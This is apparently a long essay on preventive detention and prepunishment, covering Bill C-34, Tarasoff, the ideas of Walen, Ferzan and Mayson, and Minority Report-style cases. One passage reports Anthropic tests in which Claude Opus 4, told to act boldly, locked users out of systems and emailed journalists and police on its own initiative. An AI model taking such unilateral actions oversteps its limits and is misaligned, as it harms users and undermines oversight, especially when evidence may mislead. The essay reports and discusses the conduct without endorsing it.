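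### Canada's Bill C-34

Legislatures could set the rules by statute. In Canada, Bill C-34 would enact a Digital Safety Act and create a Digital Safety Commission. The bill was still before Parliament on 19 October 2026, when the government tabled an assessment of its effects on constitutional rights. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) identifies freedom of expression, liberty and protection from unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages.

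Any law that made AI companies report dangerous users would have to respect these rights. Under the Canadian Charter, a search must intrude on privacy no more than is reasonably necessary, and a law that deprives people of liberty must not cover conduct unrelated to its purpose. A duty to report every violent remark would probably fail both tests, since it would include remarks by novelists and people who were merely angry. The Charter's fair-trial rights would not help a user whom a company had reported, because they apply only to people "charged with an offence", according to Department of Justice Canada.

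### Privacy and the fear of silence

OpenAI has to scan everyone's ChatGPT conversations to find the few users who might be dangerous. Most users have given no reason for suspicion, but a stranger will read something that a few of them believed was private. This is more intrusive than airport security, which also burdens innocent people, because months of conversation about a marriage reveal much more than a suitcase does. OpenAI reduces the harm by limiting what its reviewers can see and binding them to confidentiality, but the user still doesn't know that someone is reading.

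OpenAI has accepted part of this objection. In August 2025 it said that it was not referring users at risk of suicide to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT were so private. OpenAI therefore did not think that a danger to life always outweighs privacy. One can reasonably argue for treating threats to others differently, since the potential victim has not agreed to the risk.

Referring a user to the police can also do harm. Armed officers who arrive at the home of a frightened or delusional person may make things worse, particularly if all they know about him is a few sentences he typed. In countries where the police are abusive, the user may be in more danger than anyone he threatened.

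The other worry is that troubled people will stop talking. Justice Clark argued in his *Tarasoff* dissent that patients who feared exposure would avoid treatment or hide their violent thoughts, and that the ruling might cause more violence than it prevented. Daniel might be less likely to kill if he could tell a person or a chatbot how angry he was. If he knows that this could bring the police to his door, he may say nothing, or switch to a model on his own computer that no company monitors.

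Users who have thought carefully about getting caught are the most likely to stop mentioning their plans to a chatbot. Someone who still types his plans into ChatGPT may be careless or may half want somebody to stop him. Over time, a well-known referral policy could therefore catch more ambivalent people and fewer determined ones.

The economist Griffin Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, compared American states before and after they imposed a mandatory duty to warn on therapists, and estimated that the duty raised homicides by about 5 per cent. This supports Clark less than it seems to. Therapy patients commit only a small share of all homicides, so their behaviour would have to change a great deal to raise the total that much, and something else may have changed in the same states. Still, the estimate is a reason not to assume that more reporting means fewer deaths.

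### Models that act on their own suspicion

So far the company has decided whether to contact the police. An AI model that can send email could also contact them itself, as one did in tests that Anthropic reported in May 2025. Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 access to a computer, an instruction to act boldly and evidence of serious wrongdoing by users. The model often locked the users out of systems they were using, or emailed journalists and law enforcement. Anthropic warned that the model could do the same if the evidence was misleading.

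In the constitution it published in January 2026, which sets out how Claude should think and behave, Anthropic asks Claude to rule out reporting people to outsiders without authorisation, at least for now. Anthropic concedes that a conscientious professional might sometimes make such a report, but gives three reasons for the restriction: Claude's judgement is not yet good enough, mistakes could do serious harm, and society has no arrangements for AI systems that report people on their own initiative.

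Claude can still respond within the conversation. It should explain how to whittle a knife if a user asks, but refuse if he says he wants the knife to kill his sister. It can also address his stated intent, and it may stay wary for the rest of the conversation even if he claims he was joking. When someone's life is at risk, Claude should always be willing to direct people to emergency services.

Anthropic also suggests that Claude imagine a thousand different people sending the same message and choose the response that would be best across all of them. This suits a system that talks to millions of people, because its answer to one message is in effect a policy for everyone who sends it. If one of the thousand is dangerous, a policy of calling the police would also report 999 harmless people.

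OpenAI takes a different approach but also discourages its models from intervening on their own. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, sets a chain of command from OpenAI to developers to users. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, and that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. The October 2025 version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), tells models not to appoint themselves enforcers of law or morality, for example through whistleblowing or vigilantism. It also tells them to default to inaction when two of the highest-ranking rules conflict.

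OpenAI released a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, reorganised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers it similar to the old version in philosophy and practice.

Both companies leave reporting to people, who can look at an account's history and consult an expert. A model in a single conversation often can't check what it reads. Anyone who picked up Daniel's unlocked phone could type a threat in his name, and if the model could call the police by itself, this would be an easy way to harass him. But people don't handle every step, because reasoning models help choose which conversations the reviewers see, and ChatGPT will soon be able to end some chats without human approval.

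The new Model Spec also contains a principle that applies to Daniel, although OpenAI wrote it for ordinary requests. In its example, a user is about to send an angry email that he may regret. According to the passage Mowshowitz quotes, the model can help the user reflect, but should not treat its prediction of what he might eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made".

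## May a responsible person who has done nothing be restrained?

OpenAI's principle about the angry email closely resembles a view in the philosophy of crime. Many philosophers think detaining Daniel on Monday would wrong him even if the forecast were accurate, because he has not yet made the choice that would justify detention. Others think the danger to his former partner could be reason enough to detain him.

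### The autonomy objection

The case for leaving Daniel at liberty goes roughly like this:

1. A responsible agent can understand the reasons against a crime and act on them.
2. Other people must leave such a person free to decide against the crime, unless he has lost that claim through an earlier wrong.
3. Detaining him because they expect him to decide badly takes the decision away from him.
4. Daniel is a responsible agent and has done nothing wrong.
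5. So nobody may detain him on Monday.

Duff holds a version of this view, as do the legal scholars Stephen Morse and Alec Walen. Law & Liberty's *The Preventive State* gives the legal philosopher Michael Corrado's statement of the traditional rule: the state may control responsible people by force only through punishment and the threat of punishment, however dangerous they are. Under this rule, the state may warn Daniel that murder carries a life sentence, but must then let him decide whether to heed the warning.

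The rule still allows the detention of people whose illness prevents them from responding to reasons, since they can't make the decision that the objection protects. Walen (2011) would also allow it for some offenders, arguing in *A Punitive Precondition for Preventive Detention* that a criminal can forfeit the presumption that he will obey the law, just as he can forfeit his liberty. A just sentence could therefore leave him open to preventive detention later. Neither exception applies to Daniel, who is neither ill nor an offender.

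Walen accepts the obvious reply that predicting a choice doesn't make it any less free. His point in *Prevention and the Limits of the Criminal Law* (2013) is moral and doesn't depend on whether Daniel is able to choose well. He thinks it disrespectful to treat a responsible person as someone who will do wrong, even when the prediction is correct.

Walen makes an exception if the harm is imminent and there is no alternative. The police must not detain a dangerous man if they could watch him instead and would probably catch him in a lesser crime, such as an attempt, before he hurt anyone. A police force with few officers to spare would often have no alternative to detention, but a superintelligence would rarely lack one. By Walen's test, it would therefore have less justification than the police for detaining Daniel early, although constant surveillance is also a serious intrusion.

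If the objection is accepted, Daniel's former partner bears the risk. Duff accepts that citizens of a liberal democracy must live with some risk that others will commit crimes against them, but he was discussing defendants awaiting trial, most of whom are not very dangerous. It is much harder to ask one woman to accept a 90 per cent chance of dying on Friday out of respect for the man who would kill her. If detention were the only way to protect her, her danger would seem an almost decisive reason to reject the objection. There is usually another way, so the objection remains a good argument against detention, but it does little to justify doing nothing.

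### The man at the hostel door

The legal philosopher Victor Tadros once shared Duff's view but now rejects it. He points out that parents act on predictions about their children all the time, and asks why adults are different. In Tadros's main example, which Walen discusses, a violent racist named X, who has little self-control, knocks at the door of a hostel on a freezing night. Most of the people inside are black. Jane, who decides whom to admit, has good reason to think that X may attack one of them and that nobody could easily stop him. But if she turns him away, he may become seriously ill from the cold.

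Most people would let Jane refuse X. Tadros adds that her reasons are at least as good if X is sane as if he is psychotic, because a sane man could have avoided becoming dangerous by using better judgement and learning to restrain himself. Being a responsible agent doesn't seem to protect X at all.

Walen answers that Jane has a special duty to the people in the hostel, whereas a state owes as much concern to the person it detains as to his possible victims. He also suspects that the example depends on X's past violence, through which X may have lost the presumption that he will behave. Walen doubts that Jane could turn X away so readily if he held vile opinions but had never acted on them.

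Daniel has no such past, so Walen's second answer works well for him. The example also involves only keeping a man out of one building, so it supports an order to stay away from the former partner's street better than it supports detention.

Douglas Husak, another legal philosopher, would let the criminal law detain people for traits that predict danger, if they can control those traits. Daniel might have a bad temper that he has neglected for years, but so do many people who never kill anyone, and his failing is no worse than theirs. Only the forecast sets him apart on Monday, and he can't control that.

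### The quarantine analogy

Health officials may confine a woman with a dangerous infection, even if she is sane and caught it through no fault of her own, because she endangers others and nothing milder would protect them. A violent man may be just as dangerous. If danger justifies quarantine, the state may confine him on the same terms.

The philosopher Ferdinand Schoeman made this argument in 1979, and Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso have since built a theory of criminal justice around it. They deny that people have the kind of free will that would make them deserve to suffer for what they do. Pereboom (2021), in *Crime Protection and Compassion*, calls this kind of desert "basic", meaning that it does not rest on any further moral reason, such as deterrence. Without it, they need another reason for confining dangerous offenders. *Criminal Justice As Social Justice*, a review of one of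 Caruso's books, explains that he relies on the right of self-defence. Under the theory, the state may confine only people who pose a serious threat, must use the least restrictive measure that works, and must look after those it confines.

Thomas Douglas, in *Is Preventive Detention Morally Worse than Quarantine?* (2019), considers six reasons for thinking that preventive detention is always worse than quarantine in some respect, and rejects them all. For example, being labelled violent carries a stigma, but so does having HIV, and that stigma is often moral. Calling someone dangerous may make him so, just as quarantining a healthy person among the sick may infect her. Quarantine doesn't always prevent more harm than detention either, since in a pandemic it may confine people who probably aren't infected.

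Douglas claims only that detention is not always worse, and he is writing about offenders who have already served the punishment they deserved. Daniel differs from them, and from the woman with the infection, because he will hurt nobody unless he decides to. Pereboom and Caruso could reply that his decision, like her infection, has causes he doesn't control. But someone might talk Daniel out of murder, which can't be done with an infection. Pereboom and Caruso would also favour talking to him, since their theory requires the mildest measure that works. If every milder measure failed, they could support detaining him even if he was still undecided, which Duff could not accept.

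### Liability to preventive force

Ferzan (2011) notes in *Beyond Crime and Commitment* that neither the criminal law nor the commitment of the mentally ill does much about a sane person who is on the way to committing a crime. She fills this gap with an argument from self-defence.

Ferzan contrasts two threats. In one, a man points a gun at someone and announces that he will kill him. In the other, an enemy has pushed an innocent man into a well, and his fall will kill the person at the bottom unless that person disintegrates him with a ray gun. Philosophers disagree about whether the person at the bottom may do so. If he may, it is only because it would be unfair to make him put the falling man's life before his own. The gunman, by contrast, has made himself *liable* to defensive force, which means he has given up his right to complain about it. He can't object that he might have missed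 or changed his mind.

Ferzan's argument for restraint then has three steps:

1. A person who culpably threatens another gives up his complaint against the force needed to stop him.
2. Someone who has decided to commit a crime and acted on that decision culpably threatens the victim.
3. So the state does not wrong him by doing what is needed to stop him.

This fits the autonomy objection better than quarantine does, because the state responds to a choice the person has already made. Duff himself thinks people become liable to coercion once they "embark on a criminal enterprise". He and Ferzan disagree mainly about whether the state may respond outside the criminal law.

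How the argument applies to Daniel depends on what he has decided by Monday. He is liable if he has resolved to kill her and bought ammunition to do it, but the answer is less clear if he has resolved to kill her and done nothing about it. *Culpable Aggression* (Ferzan 2012) argues that a defender doesn't wrong an aggressor by using necessary force if the aggressor intends to kill without justification or excuse. Ferzan's requirement of an outward act is a safeguard against abuse by a state, but a superintelligence would have at least as much power to abuse.

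If Daniel has decided nothing, he isn't liable to anything, however accurate the forecast is. In that respect he is like the man falling down the well. But Daniel can still stop himself, which makes it harder to justify using force against him so early.

### Paying the person restrained

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that a community may forbid someone to do something risky, even if she would never have hurt anyone, as long as it compensates her for the disadvantage. For example, it may stop a person with epilepsy from driving if it helps her to get around in other ways. He reasoned that she gives something up for other people's safety, so they should make up for her loss. Nozick thought that the same principle might permit preventive detention, but that the public might then have to house detainees in a pleasant fenced area with hotels and leisure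 facilities.

Nozick also thought restraint might be legitimate for people who can no longer make an effective decision and are more like machines already set going. But if the feared harm depends on a wrong decision that the person has yet to make, his principles rule out restraint, with or without payment. So he would not allow anyone to detain Daniel, even in a good hotel, before Daniel had made up his mind.

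Corrado (1996) is less cautious, arguing in *Punishment and the Wild Beast of Prey* that compensating people in preventive detention would be both fair and efficient. It would be efficient because a police force that has to pay for each week of detention will look harder for a cheaper alternative. The state would have to pay everyone it detained, because no later event would show which of them would have offended. Daniel would therefore be compensated even if he would have killed her. On Monday he has done nothing to deserve losing his liberty, though paying him may seem galling.

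Payment would do less to restrain a superintelligence, which might have plenty of money. Nor would it remove the disrespect that Walen objects to.

### The consequentialist case

Consequentialists judge an action by its results. They would allow detention if it prevented more harm than it caused and nothing else would do better, whether or not the person was ill or had done wrong. The legal scholar Sandra Mayson defends this position in *A Consequentialist Framework for Prevention* (2022). She suggests that it might protect liberty better than the prevailing approach, which reserves detention for the "mad or bad". Under that approach, a court that has found a mental disorder or a past crime may not look closely at whether detention does any good, whereas a consequentialist would require a good result in every case.

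The calculation must give full weight to the harm to the person detained. Stevenson and Mayson's *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* (2022) surveyed people on whether they would rather be the victim of a crime or spend time in jail. Their answers suggested that even a short jail stay is so harmful that only a very high risk of serious crime could justify it.

A few days in a cell would still be a small harm compared with a 90 per cent chance of a killing. For a consequentialist, the main reason not to detain Daniel is that milder measures work nearly as well. In the earlier example, a conversation lowered the risk to 8 per cent and removing the gun lowered it to 5. A consequentialist would probably take the gun, because reducing the chance of a death by 3 percentage points matters more than letting Daniel keep his gun for those few weeks. If a curfew would lower the risk to 4 per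 cent, she might well impose that too. She could justify each extra measure in the same way, and would never count the fact that Daniel has done nothing as a reason to stop.

Tadros, who defends some restraints on people who have not been to trial, worries that the usual argument for them does not account for the separateness of persons, the idea that a benefit to one person does not make up for a loss to another. The former partner's safety benefits her but not Daniel. Compensation would help with this worry because it gives something to the person who bears the loss.

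### The parity argument

In *Dangerous Defendants*, Mayson (2018) imagines an American state that runs a risk tool on everyone who visits its motor-vehicle office and jails anyone with at least a 16 per cent chance of arrest in the next six months. Most people would be appalled. Yet the defendants whom Florida's pre-trial tool classes as high risk pose about the same risk, and courts elsewhere detain defendants based on similar scores.

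Mayson's argument concerns detention to prevent new crimes, not detention to stop a defendant from fleeing or threatening witnesses. It starts from the principle that like cases should be treated alike. A pending charge may be evidence that someone is dangerous, but a good risk estimate already takes that evidence into account. If a defendant and a person who faces no charge pose the same risk, the state therefore has no more authority to detain the defendant than the other person. Mayson calls this the parity principle.

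One objection is that the defendant has probably done something wrong, and so has a weaker claim to liberty. Mayson replies that fewer than 70 per cent of felony arrests in the United States lead to a conviction, and that the state shouldn't take away someone's liberty for guilt it hasn't proved.

Larry Laudan and Ronald Allen argue instead that a state is responsible for what a dangerous defendant does if it had him in custody and let him go. Mayson answers with an example in which officials quarantine a nurse who has treated Ebola patients. A week after they release her, she assaults someone at home. Nobody would blame the state, because it had no right to keep her. The state would be responsible for what the defendant does only if it had a right to hold him, so Laudan and Allen can't use its responsibility to show that it has that right.

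Detaining someone who is already in custody is also slightly cheaper than detaining someone who is free. Mayson estimates that holding an average felony defendant until trial costs about $40,300, and that arresting a free person would add about $900. By her figures, detention to prevent a serious assault would be worth its cost once the risk reached 33.6 per cent for the defendant and 34.4 per cent for the free person.

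None of this shows whether the state should detain both people or neither. Mayson mainly uses parity to argue for releasing defendants, on the grounds that if a 16 per cent risk is not enough to jail a motorist, it is not enough to jail a defendant. But Ball (2020), in *The Peter Parker Problem*, draws the opposite implication, that if risk justifies detaining people after an arrest, it also justifies detaining equally risky people who have not been arrested.

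Mayson recognises this danger. She hopes a rule covering everyone would be harder to abuse, because voters would have to accept it for themselves and their families. She also expects few people without a violent record to qualify for restraint, since past violence is the best predictor of future violence.

Accurate forecasts would remove that second reassurance. In the data behind the most widely used American pre-trial tool, defendants flagged for violence had only an 8.6 per cent chance of arrest for a violent crime within six months. Daniel has no record, but his risk is far higher. Anyone who accepts both parity and the detention of those defendants must accept that the state could detain him too, at least if nothing milder would work. Duff avoids this result because he opposes detaining either Daniel or the defendants on grounds of dangerousness.

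### Escaping the criminal law, or hiding inside it

Andrew Ashworth has accused governments of using civil orders to get around the presumption of innocence. Ferzan finds two complaints in this accusation. One is that only a criminal trial may decide whether someone is to blame. She replies that other bodies already do so, as when a financial regulator brings a civil case for fraud. In her view, the criminal trial has priority only once a prosecution has begun, which would protect a defendant awaiting trial but not Daniel.

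The other objection is that a civil process should protect people as well as a criminal trial does. Ferzan compares the mistakes possible in each. A wrongful conviction condemns an innocent person and often leaves the real culprit free. When the state restrains someone who was never going to offend, there may be no culprit left free, but when it fails to restrain someone who was going to offend, there will be a victim. She also thinks "I wasn't going to" is a weaker complaint than "I didn't". These differences support a lower standard of proof than a criminal trial requires. She still leans towards the criminal standard, because the state has far greater resources than the person it is acting against, and because fear about security leads governments to overreact.

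Ferzan's comparison of mistakes is convincing, but she may underrate the harm of a false finding. If a court announced that Daniel intended to kill a woman, his neighbours and employer would hardly care that the proceedings were civil. The imbalance of resources would also be much greater if the accuser were a superintelligence that held most of the evidence and understood it far better than his lawyer. So her own reasons for strict protections would apply more strongly.

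Beyleveld and Brownsword, in *Punitive and Preventive Justice in an Era of Profiling, Smart Prediction*, support Ashworth with a different argument. They argue that nobody can pursue any purpose without certain basic conditions, such as life, so everyone must claim a right to those conditions and grant others the same right. The state must therefore respect these rights whether it calls a measure punishment or prevention. This is a good reason not to let the label decide how much protection Daniel gets. But it doesn't settle what to do when his liberty conflicts with his former partner's life, since both have rights of this kind.

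In 2001 the legal scholar Paul Robinson made almost the reverse of Ashworth's complaint, objecting that American legislatures were using long prison sentences to hold dangerous offenders while calling the extra years punishment. Mayson notes that some shoplifters are more dangerous than some murderers. A sentence that fits such a shoplifter's theft will end too soon to protect anyone, but one based on his danger will be far more than he deserves. Robinson would have offenders serve the sentence they deserve and then, if necessary, be held in openly preventive detention.

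The same thing could happen to Daniel if English prosecutors, mainly to keep him away from her, charged him with possessing a gun with intent to endanger life. He might then spend years in prison because of a danger that would have lasted a few days, whereas an openly preventive order could end as soon as the danger passed.

Openness also carries a risk, because rules for a practice can make it respectable. The lawyer Alan Dershowitz has written about prevention since the 1960s, and Misrule of Law's *The Preventive State* (2025) describes his latest attempt to build a general legal framework for it. Federman, in *The Preventive State*, another review of the same book, recalls that Dershowitz once proposed requiring warrants for torture if officials were going to use it anyway. The warrants might have limited torture, but they would also have made it lawful.

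### Which arguments depend on error?

Some arguments against restraining Daniel depend on the possibility that the forecaster is wrong about him, but others would be just as strong if it were right.

| Argument | What happens as forecasts improve |
| --- | --- |
| Detention would sweep up harmless people | Weakens |
| A mistaken finding would ruin an innocent person's name | Weakens |
| It is disrespectful to act as if a responsible person will do wrong | No change |
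| A person is not liable to force before he has decided to do wrong | No change, though the forecaster may detect a decision sooner |
| A power to restrain people on forecasts invites abuse | No change, or grows stronger as people trust the forecasts more |
| Calling prevention punishment is dishonest | No change |
| Danger can justify confinement, as in quarantine | Strengthens, unless the forecaster also finds milder measures that work |
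| The benefits of restraint can outweigh its costs | Strengthens, with the same exception |
| Equally dangerous people should be equally detainable | No change, but it could expose many more people without a record to detention |

The legal theorist Frederick Schauer sees no clear reason to prefer punishing people after a crime to detaining them before it, if a court could be as certain of the future crime as it must be of a past one. Walen objects that this ignores choice, since a convicted person has already decided to do wrong, while a person in preventive detention may not have decided anything. Walen is right that this is more than a difference in certainty, and it also matters for whether anyone could punish Daniel in advance.

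Better forecasts would nevertheless make it more harmful to act on the autonomy objection. If a state releases 100 people whom psychiatrists consider dangerous, and the psychiatrists are as wrong as they were about the Baxstrom patients, most of the 100 will hurt nobody. If it instead leaves 100 men like Daniel free, each with a 90 per cent chance of killing someone, about 90 people will die. Few people would defend the objection if it led to that many deaths. It is much easier to defend if the intervener can protect the 100 women at risk without locking up the men, and a superintelligence would have more ways of doing so than any police force.

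## If the forecast were certain, could a person be punished in advance?

The philosopher Christopher New thought a person could be punished in advance, at least for speeding. In "Time and Punishment" (1992) he described Algy, who intends to break the speed limit on a remote Alaskan road at 10.31 the next morning. Algy and a traffic policeman, Ben, both know he will do it. Algy radios Ben and offers to pay the fine before he speeds if Ben writes the ticket now. If Ben waits until afterwards, Algy will leave the country and pay nothing. In the retelling in Futility Closet's *Speeding Indeed* (2025), Ben puts the next day's date on the ticket, collects a cheque from Algy's wife and cashes it. The next morning Algy speeds, as expected.

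New argued that if this example works, "only epistemic, rather than moral, constraints" may stop us from practising prepunishment. In other words, the only obstacle may be that we don't know enough about the future. The obvious objection is that Algy is innocent when he pays. *Compatibilist Objections to Prepunishment* (Lake, 2010) explains that New answered by separating two rules. Almost everyone accepts that nobody should be punished for a crime he never commits, but Algy will commit his. Protecting him would require a rule against punishing people for crimes they haven't committed *yet*, and New saw no good reason to accept that rule, especially when it would let Algy escape justice altogether.

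Algy's consent makes the example easier to accept, and a fine paid in advance looks rather like a fee for permission to speed. Kaiserman changes both features in *What's Wrong with Prepunishment?* In his version, Ben arrests Algy and jails him for a night against his will, knowing that Algy will speed after his release and that nobody will be able to punish him later. Kaiserman concludes that nothing is wrong with this in principle.

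### The chance to refrain

Saul Smilansky replied to New in 1994 that prepunishment fails to respect people as moral agents. Until Algy reaches the road, he can still decide to obey the law, and others should leave him this "window of moral opportunity". This objection is close to the autonomy objection to detaining Daniel, but is about punishment.

New answered in 1995 that if Ben knows what Algy will do, waiting to punish him is an empty gesture. Punishing him now takes account of how he will use his capacity to choose, so it doesn't ignore that capacity. Kaiserman compares this to a case in which Algy owns a time machine that he will never use. Algy could, in a sense, still go back and burn his car before his past offences, but nobody would think that this protects him from punishment for them.

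This is a good answer only if Ben's knowledge is secure. Suppose a court prepunishes 100 men, each of whom has a 90 per cent chance of killing someone after his release. About ten of them will never kill anyone, and for those ten the chance to refrain was worth having. The possibility of error can't be the whole objection, because courts also convict some innocent people of past crimes. But a court judging a past crime can draw on evidence such as fingerprints and witnesses, which doesn't exist for a crime that hasn't happened yet.

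Philosophers also disagree about whether anyone can deserve something because of what he will do later. Kaiserman borrows an example from the philosopher Fred Feldman, in which a soldier volunteers for a suicide mission and seems to deserve honours before he leaves. Kaiserman argues that the honours are for carrying out the mission rather than for volunteering, because if the soldier backed out at the last minute, many people would feel that he had never deserved them. That may be right, but the idea is easier to accept for medals than for prison, because a medal given by mistake does little harm to the person who receives it.

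### Moral luck

In *The time to punish and the problem of moral luck* (1997), Statman argued that New's position seems less paradoxical if it rests on a rejection of moral luck, the idea that how much blame a person deserves can depend on things outside his control. For example, two drivers may be equally reckless, but only one happens to meet a child in the road. Someone who thinks both deserve the same blame is judging their characters rather than the results.

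Statman pointed out that this goes much further than New's argument. If bad character is enough for blame, a court could punish someone before he had formed a wrongful intention. Daniel would be punishable on Monday even if the idea of killing didn't occur to him until Thursday. So would any man who would kill in Daniel's circumstances but will never face them. Tomlin (2015), in *Should Retributivists Prefer Pre-Punishment?*, doubts that this is really prepunishment, since it punishes people for what they are like now and uses the future crime only as evidence. If the crime itself matters, Statman's argument can't justify punishing Daniel for it in advance.

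### A problem for compatibilists?

Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Compatibilists believe that people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true. Smilansky (2007), in *Determinism and prepunishment*, argued that compatibilists have no principled way to resist prepunishment, which means punishing people for offences they haven't yet committed. If determinism is true and we can predict everything, a compatibilist can know that a driver will speed, and she will say that he will do it freely and deserve punishment. She also knows that he won't change his mind, so she has no reason to wait until he speeds. Most people find prepunishment wrong, so if Smilansky is right, compatibilism conflicts with ordinary morality much more than its defenders admit.

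Beebee (2008), in *Smilansky's Alleged Refutation of Compatibilism*, replied that prediction causes the difficulty, not determinism. Suppose nothing determines our choices, but the police can travel through time. They visit next week, watch a man commit a crime and come back to punish him before he acts. He could decide otherwise, but they know he won't. Libertarians, who believe that free choices are undetermined, therefore face the same problem as compatibilists. I think this sufficiently answers Smilansky's charge, though it leaves open whether prepunishment is wrong.

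Stephen Kearns gave a different answer the same year, pointing out that the punishment might cause the crime. A man jailed for an assault he hasn't committed may be so angry when he gets out that he commits it. To rule this out, a predictor must know that the crime will happen whether or not anyone punishes the man, and Kearns doubted that even a perfect predictor would know that much. Kaiserman thinks this kind of knowledge is ordinary, since we know that the sun will rise whether or not we eat a banana. But it is harder to know this about a crime, because a night in jail may well affect a man's behaviour.

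Compatibilists can also insist that people deserve punishment only for what they have done. New would call this a prejudice about time, but nothing in compatibilism requires them to agree with him. They could also argue, as Lake suggests, that a person can't be expected to see punishment as reasonable while it is still up to him whether the crime happens. This argument works best for someone like Daniel, who may have no idea on Monday that he is going to kill anyone. It works less well for Algy, who has planned his offence.

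### What retributivists should prefer

Retributivists believe that criminals deserve punishment and that punishing them is a matter of justice. According to New, they in particular should accept prepunishment, at least when the alternative is no punishment at all. Tomlin asks which they should prefer when it is possible to punish either before or after the crime, and his answer depends on two questions.

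One question is whether it matters if punishment is delayed. Suppose Anna and Mattie commit a crime together, and Anna is punished at once but Mattie only ten years later. Some retributivists see ten years of injustice in this, while others care only that both eventually get what they deserve. The other question is when a person starts to deserve punishment. A future murderer might deserve it already. Or he might be like a customer who has paid for goods that haven't arrived, in which case his punishment is unjust until he commits the crime.

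| | He already deserves punishment | He deserves it only after the crime |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Delay is unjust** | Punish beforehand | Usually punish afterwards, unless that would mean a much longer delay |
| **Only the final balance matters** | No preference | No preference, or punish afterwards |

The right-hand column is based on the assumption that punishing someone who doesn't yet deserve it is worse than leaving a guilty person unpunished for the same length of time. Many people accept something like this, and it helps explain why criminal courts require so much proof.

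The top left answer is the strangest because it makes ordinary punishment a second best that we accept only because we can't see the future. It also leaves open how early a person could deserve punishment. Punishing a baby for a murder he will commit in forty years would be repugnant. Kaiserman replies that it would be just as repugnant to punish a very old man who can't remember his crime or feel remorse for it, so the timing may not be the problem. Tomlin is not a committed retributivist and doubts that prepunishment is permissible at all. He notes that some readers will take the top left answer as a reason to reject one of the views that lead to it.

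### Why certainty helps punishment and prevention differently

Algy's night in jail doesn't stop him from speeding, and it isn't meant to. If it did stop him, Ben would have punished him for an offence that never took place. Anyone who locks Daniel up on Monday wants to prevent the predicted harm.

Let *a* be the chance that a person commits the crime if nobody intervenes, and *b* the chance that he commits it even if he is locked up for a few days. Detention lowers the risk by *a* − *b*, so it prevents the most crime when *a* is high and *b* is close to zero. But if the detention is punishment in advance, he deserves it only if he still commits the crime afterwards, so prepunishment requires *b* to be close to one.

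The chance that Algy will offend is 100 per cent whether or not he spends a night in jail, so jailing him prevents nothing. Suppose that holding Daniel until the danger has passed would lower the risk that he commits murder from 90 per cent to 2. Holding him would be very effective as prevention but indefensible as punishment for murder, because there would be a 98 per cent chance that the murder never happened. A forecast that put *a*, the risk if he is not held, at 99 per cent would strengthen the case for stopping him but not the case for punishing him.

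Suppose Ben could punish Algy for speeding before Algy does it. Anyone able to jail a person in advance could usually prevent the crime instead, and while Ben is still deciding whether to prevent it, he can't know that it will happen. Kaiserman replies that the steps needed to prevent a crime may be too severe. Algy will speed as soon as he gets the chance, so only life imprisonment or constant surveillance would stop him, and either would be grossly disproportionate to a speeding offence. Ben can reasonably decide not to try, and he then knows that Algy will speed.

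This answer works for speeding but not for murder. Watching Daniel closely until the danger has passed would be a proportionate way to save a woman's life. A forecaster who could save her but instead punished him and let the murder happen would do something much worse than punish him too early. That leaves advance punishment only for murders that nobody can prevent or punish afterwards, and a superintelligence would probably encounter very few of those.

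### "The Minority Report" and real attempts

In Philip K. Dick's story, three mutants foresee murders, and the police arrest and punish the future murderers before they can act. Greene (2022) argues in *The Real-Life Issue of Prepunishment* that this is equivalent to some convictions for attempted murder, though philosophers usually treat it as fantasy. Following Smilansky, he uses "prepunishment" to include punishment for a crime that the arrest prevents.

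Greene compares two versions of one case. In the first, mutants report that John will soon murder his former wife unless the police intervene, so the police arrest him for "future murder". In the second, John's friends report the same thing, and detectives follow him, arrest him as he approaches her house with a gun, and charge him with attempted murder. Greene thinks neither of the two obvious differences matters morally. The evidence comes from a different source, but only its quality matters. The name of the crime also differs, but "future murder" is the wrong name, since no murder ever happens. In both versions the police act because of what John would have done if they had left him alone.

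Whether the court also *punishes* John for what he would have done depends on how we interpret the law of attempts. Greene distinguishes two interpretations. On the actual interpretation, John's crime consists of his intention and the steps he took. On the counterfactual interpretation, his crime is that he would have killed her, and his intention and steps are only evidence of that. Greene finds some support for the counterfactual interpretation in the Model Penal Code, a model statute that many American states have drawn on. Under the Code, a person who freely gives up his plan is not guilty of an attempt, which makes sense if the crime depends on what he would have done. The Code also generally treats an attempt as seriously as the completed crime.

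Greene accepts that the actual interpretation can explain these rules too. For example, the law might excuse someone who gives up his plan even though he has already done wrong. Greene claims only that the counterfactual interpretation best describes some real convictions. If so, philosophers who condemn prepunishment must either call for changes to the law or stop assuming that common sense supports them.

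He is right that the story is less fantastic than it looks, but one kind of case counts against the counterfactual reading. Suppose the police arrest John at the gate, and a perfect forecaster later shows that he would have turned back at the door. The Code protects people who *have* abandoned their plans, and John had not. Greene could reply that the law uses simple rules because courts don't have perfect forecasters. But if courts did have them, the same reasoning would make John's steps towards the house unnecessary for a conviction, and Daniel could be convicted on Monday, before he had taken any step. I think this is a strong reason to prefer the actual interpretation, on which the court punishes John for something he did.

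### Why prepunishment would not deter

Greene's other argument is for people who judge punishment by its results. In *The Consequentialist Problem with Prepunishment* (2021), he disputes most philosophers' assumption that prepunishment would deter crime about as well as ordinary punishment does. He imagines a company, MegaTech, that lets its employees collect their own pay from a vault on Fridays. On Monday it predicts who would steal and fires them. An employee who still has her job on Friday knows that the firings are over and that nothing she does in the vault can change Monday's prediction. If only fear of punishment keeps her honest, she now has no reason not to steal, and the company, foreseeing this, fires her on Monday.

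Under ordinary punishment she would never have stolen anything. Greene calls people like her "grudgingly compliant". A legal system that relied entirely on prepunishment would punish them as well as determined criminals, because it would catch everyone who would break the law if they could get away with it. There are very few convictions in Dick's story, but Greene expects that such a system would produce far more than there are now, unless people quickly changed what they wanted or found ways to avoid temptation.

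Combining both kinds of punishment helps, but the balance between them matters:

| Chance of punishment beforehand | Chance afterwards, if missed | Overall chance | Risk the offender still faces when deciding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 80% | 10% | 82% | 10% |
| 10% | 80% | 82% | 80% |

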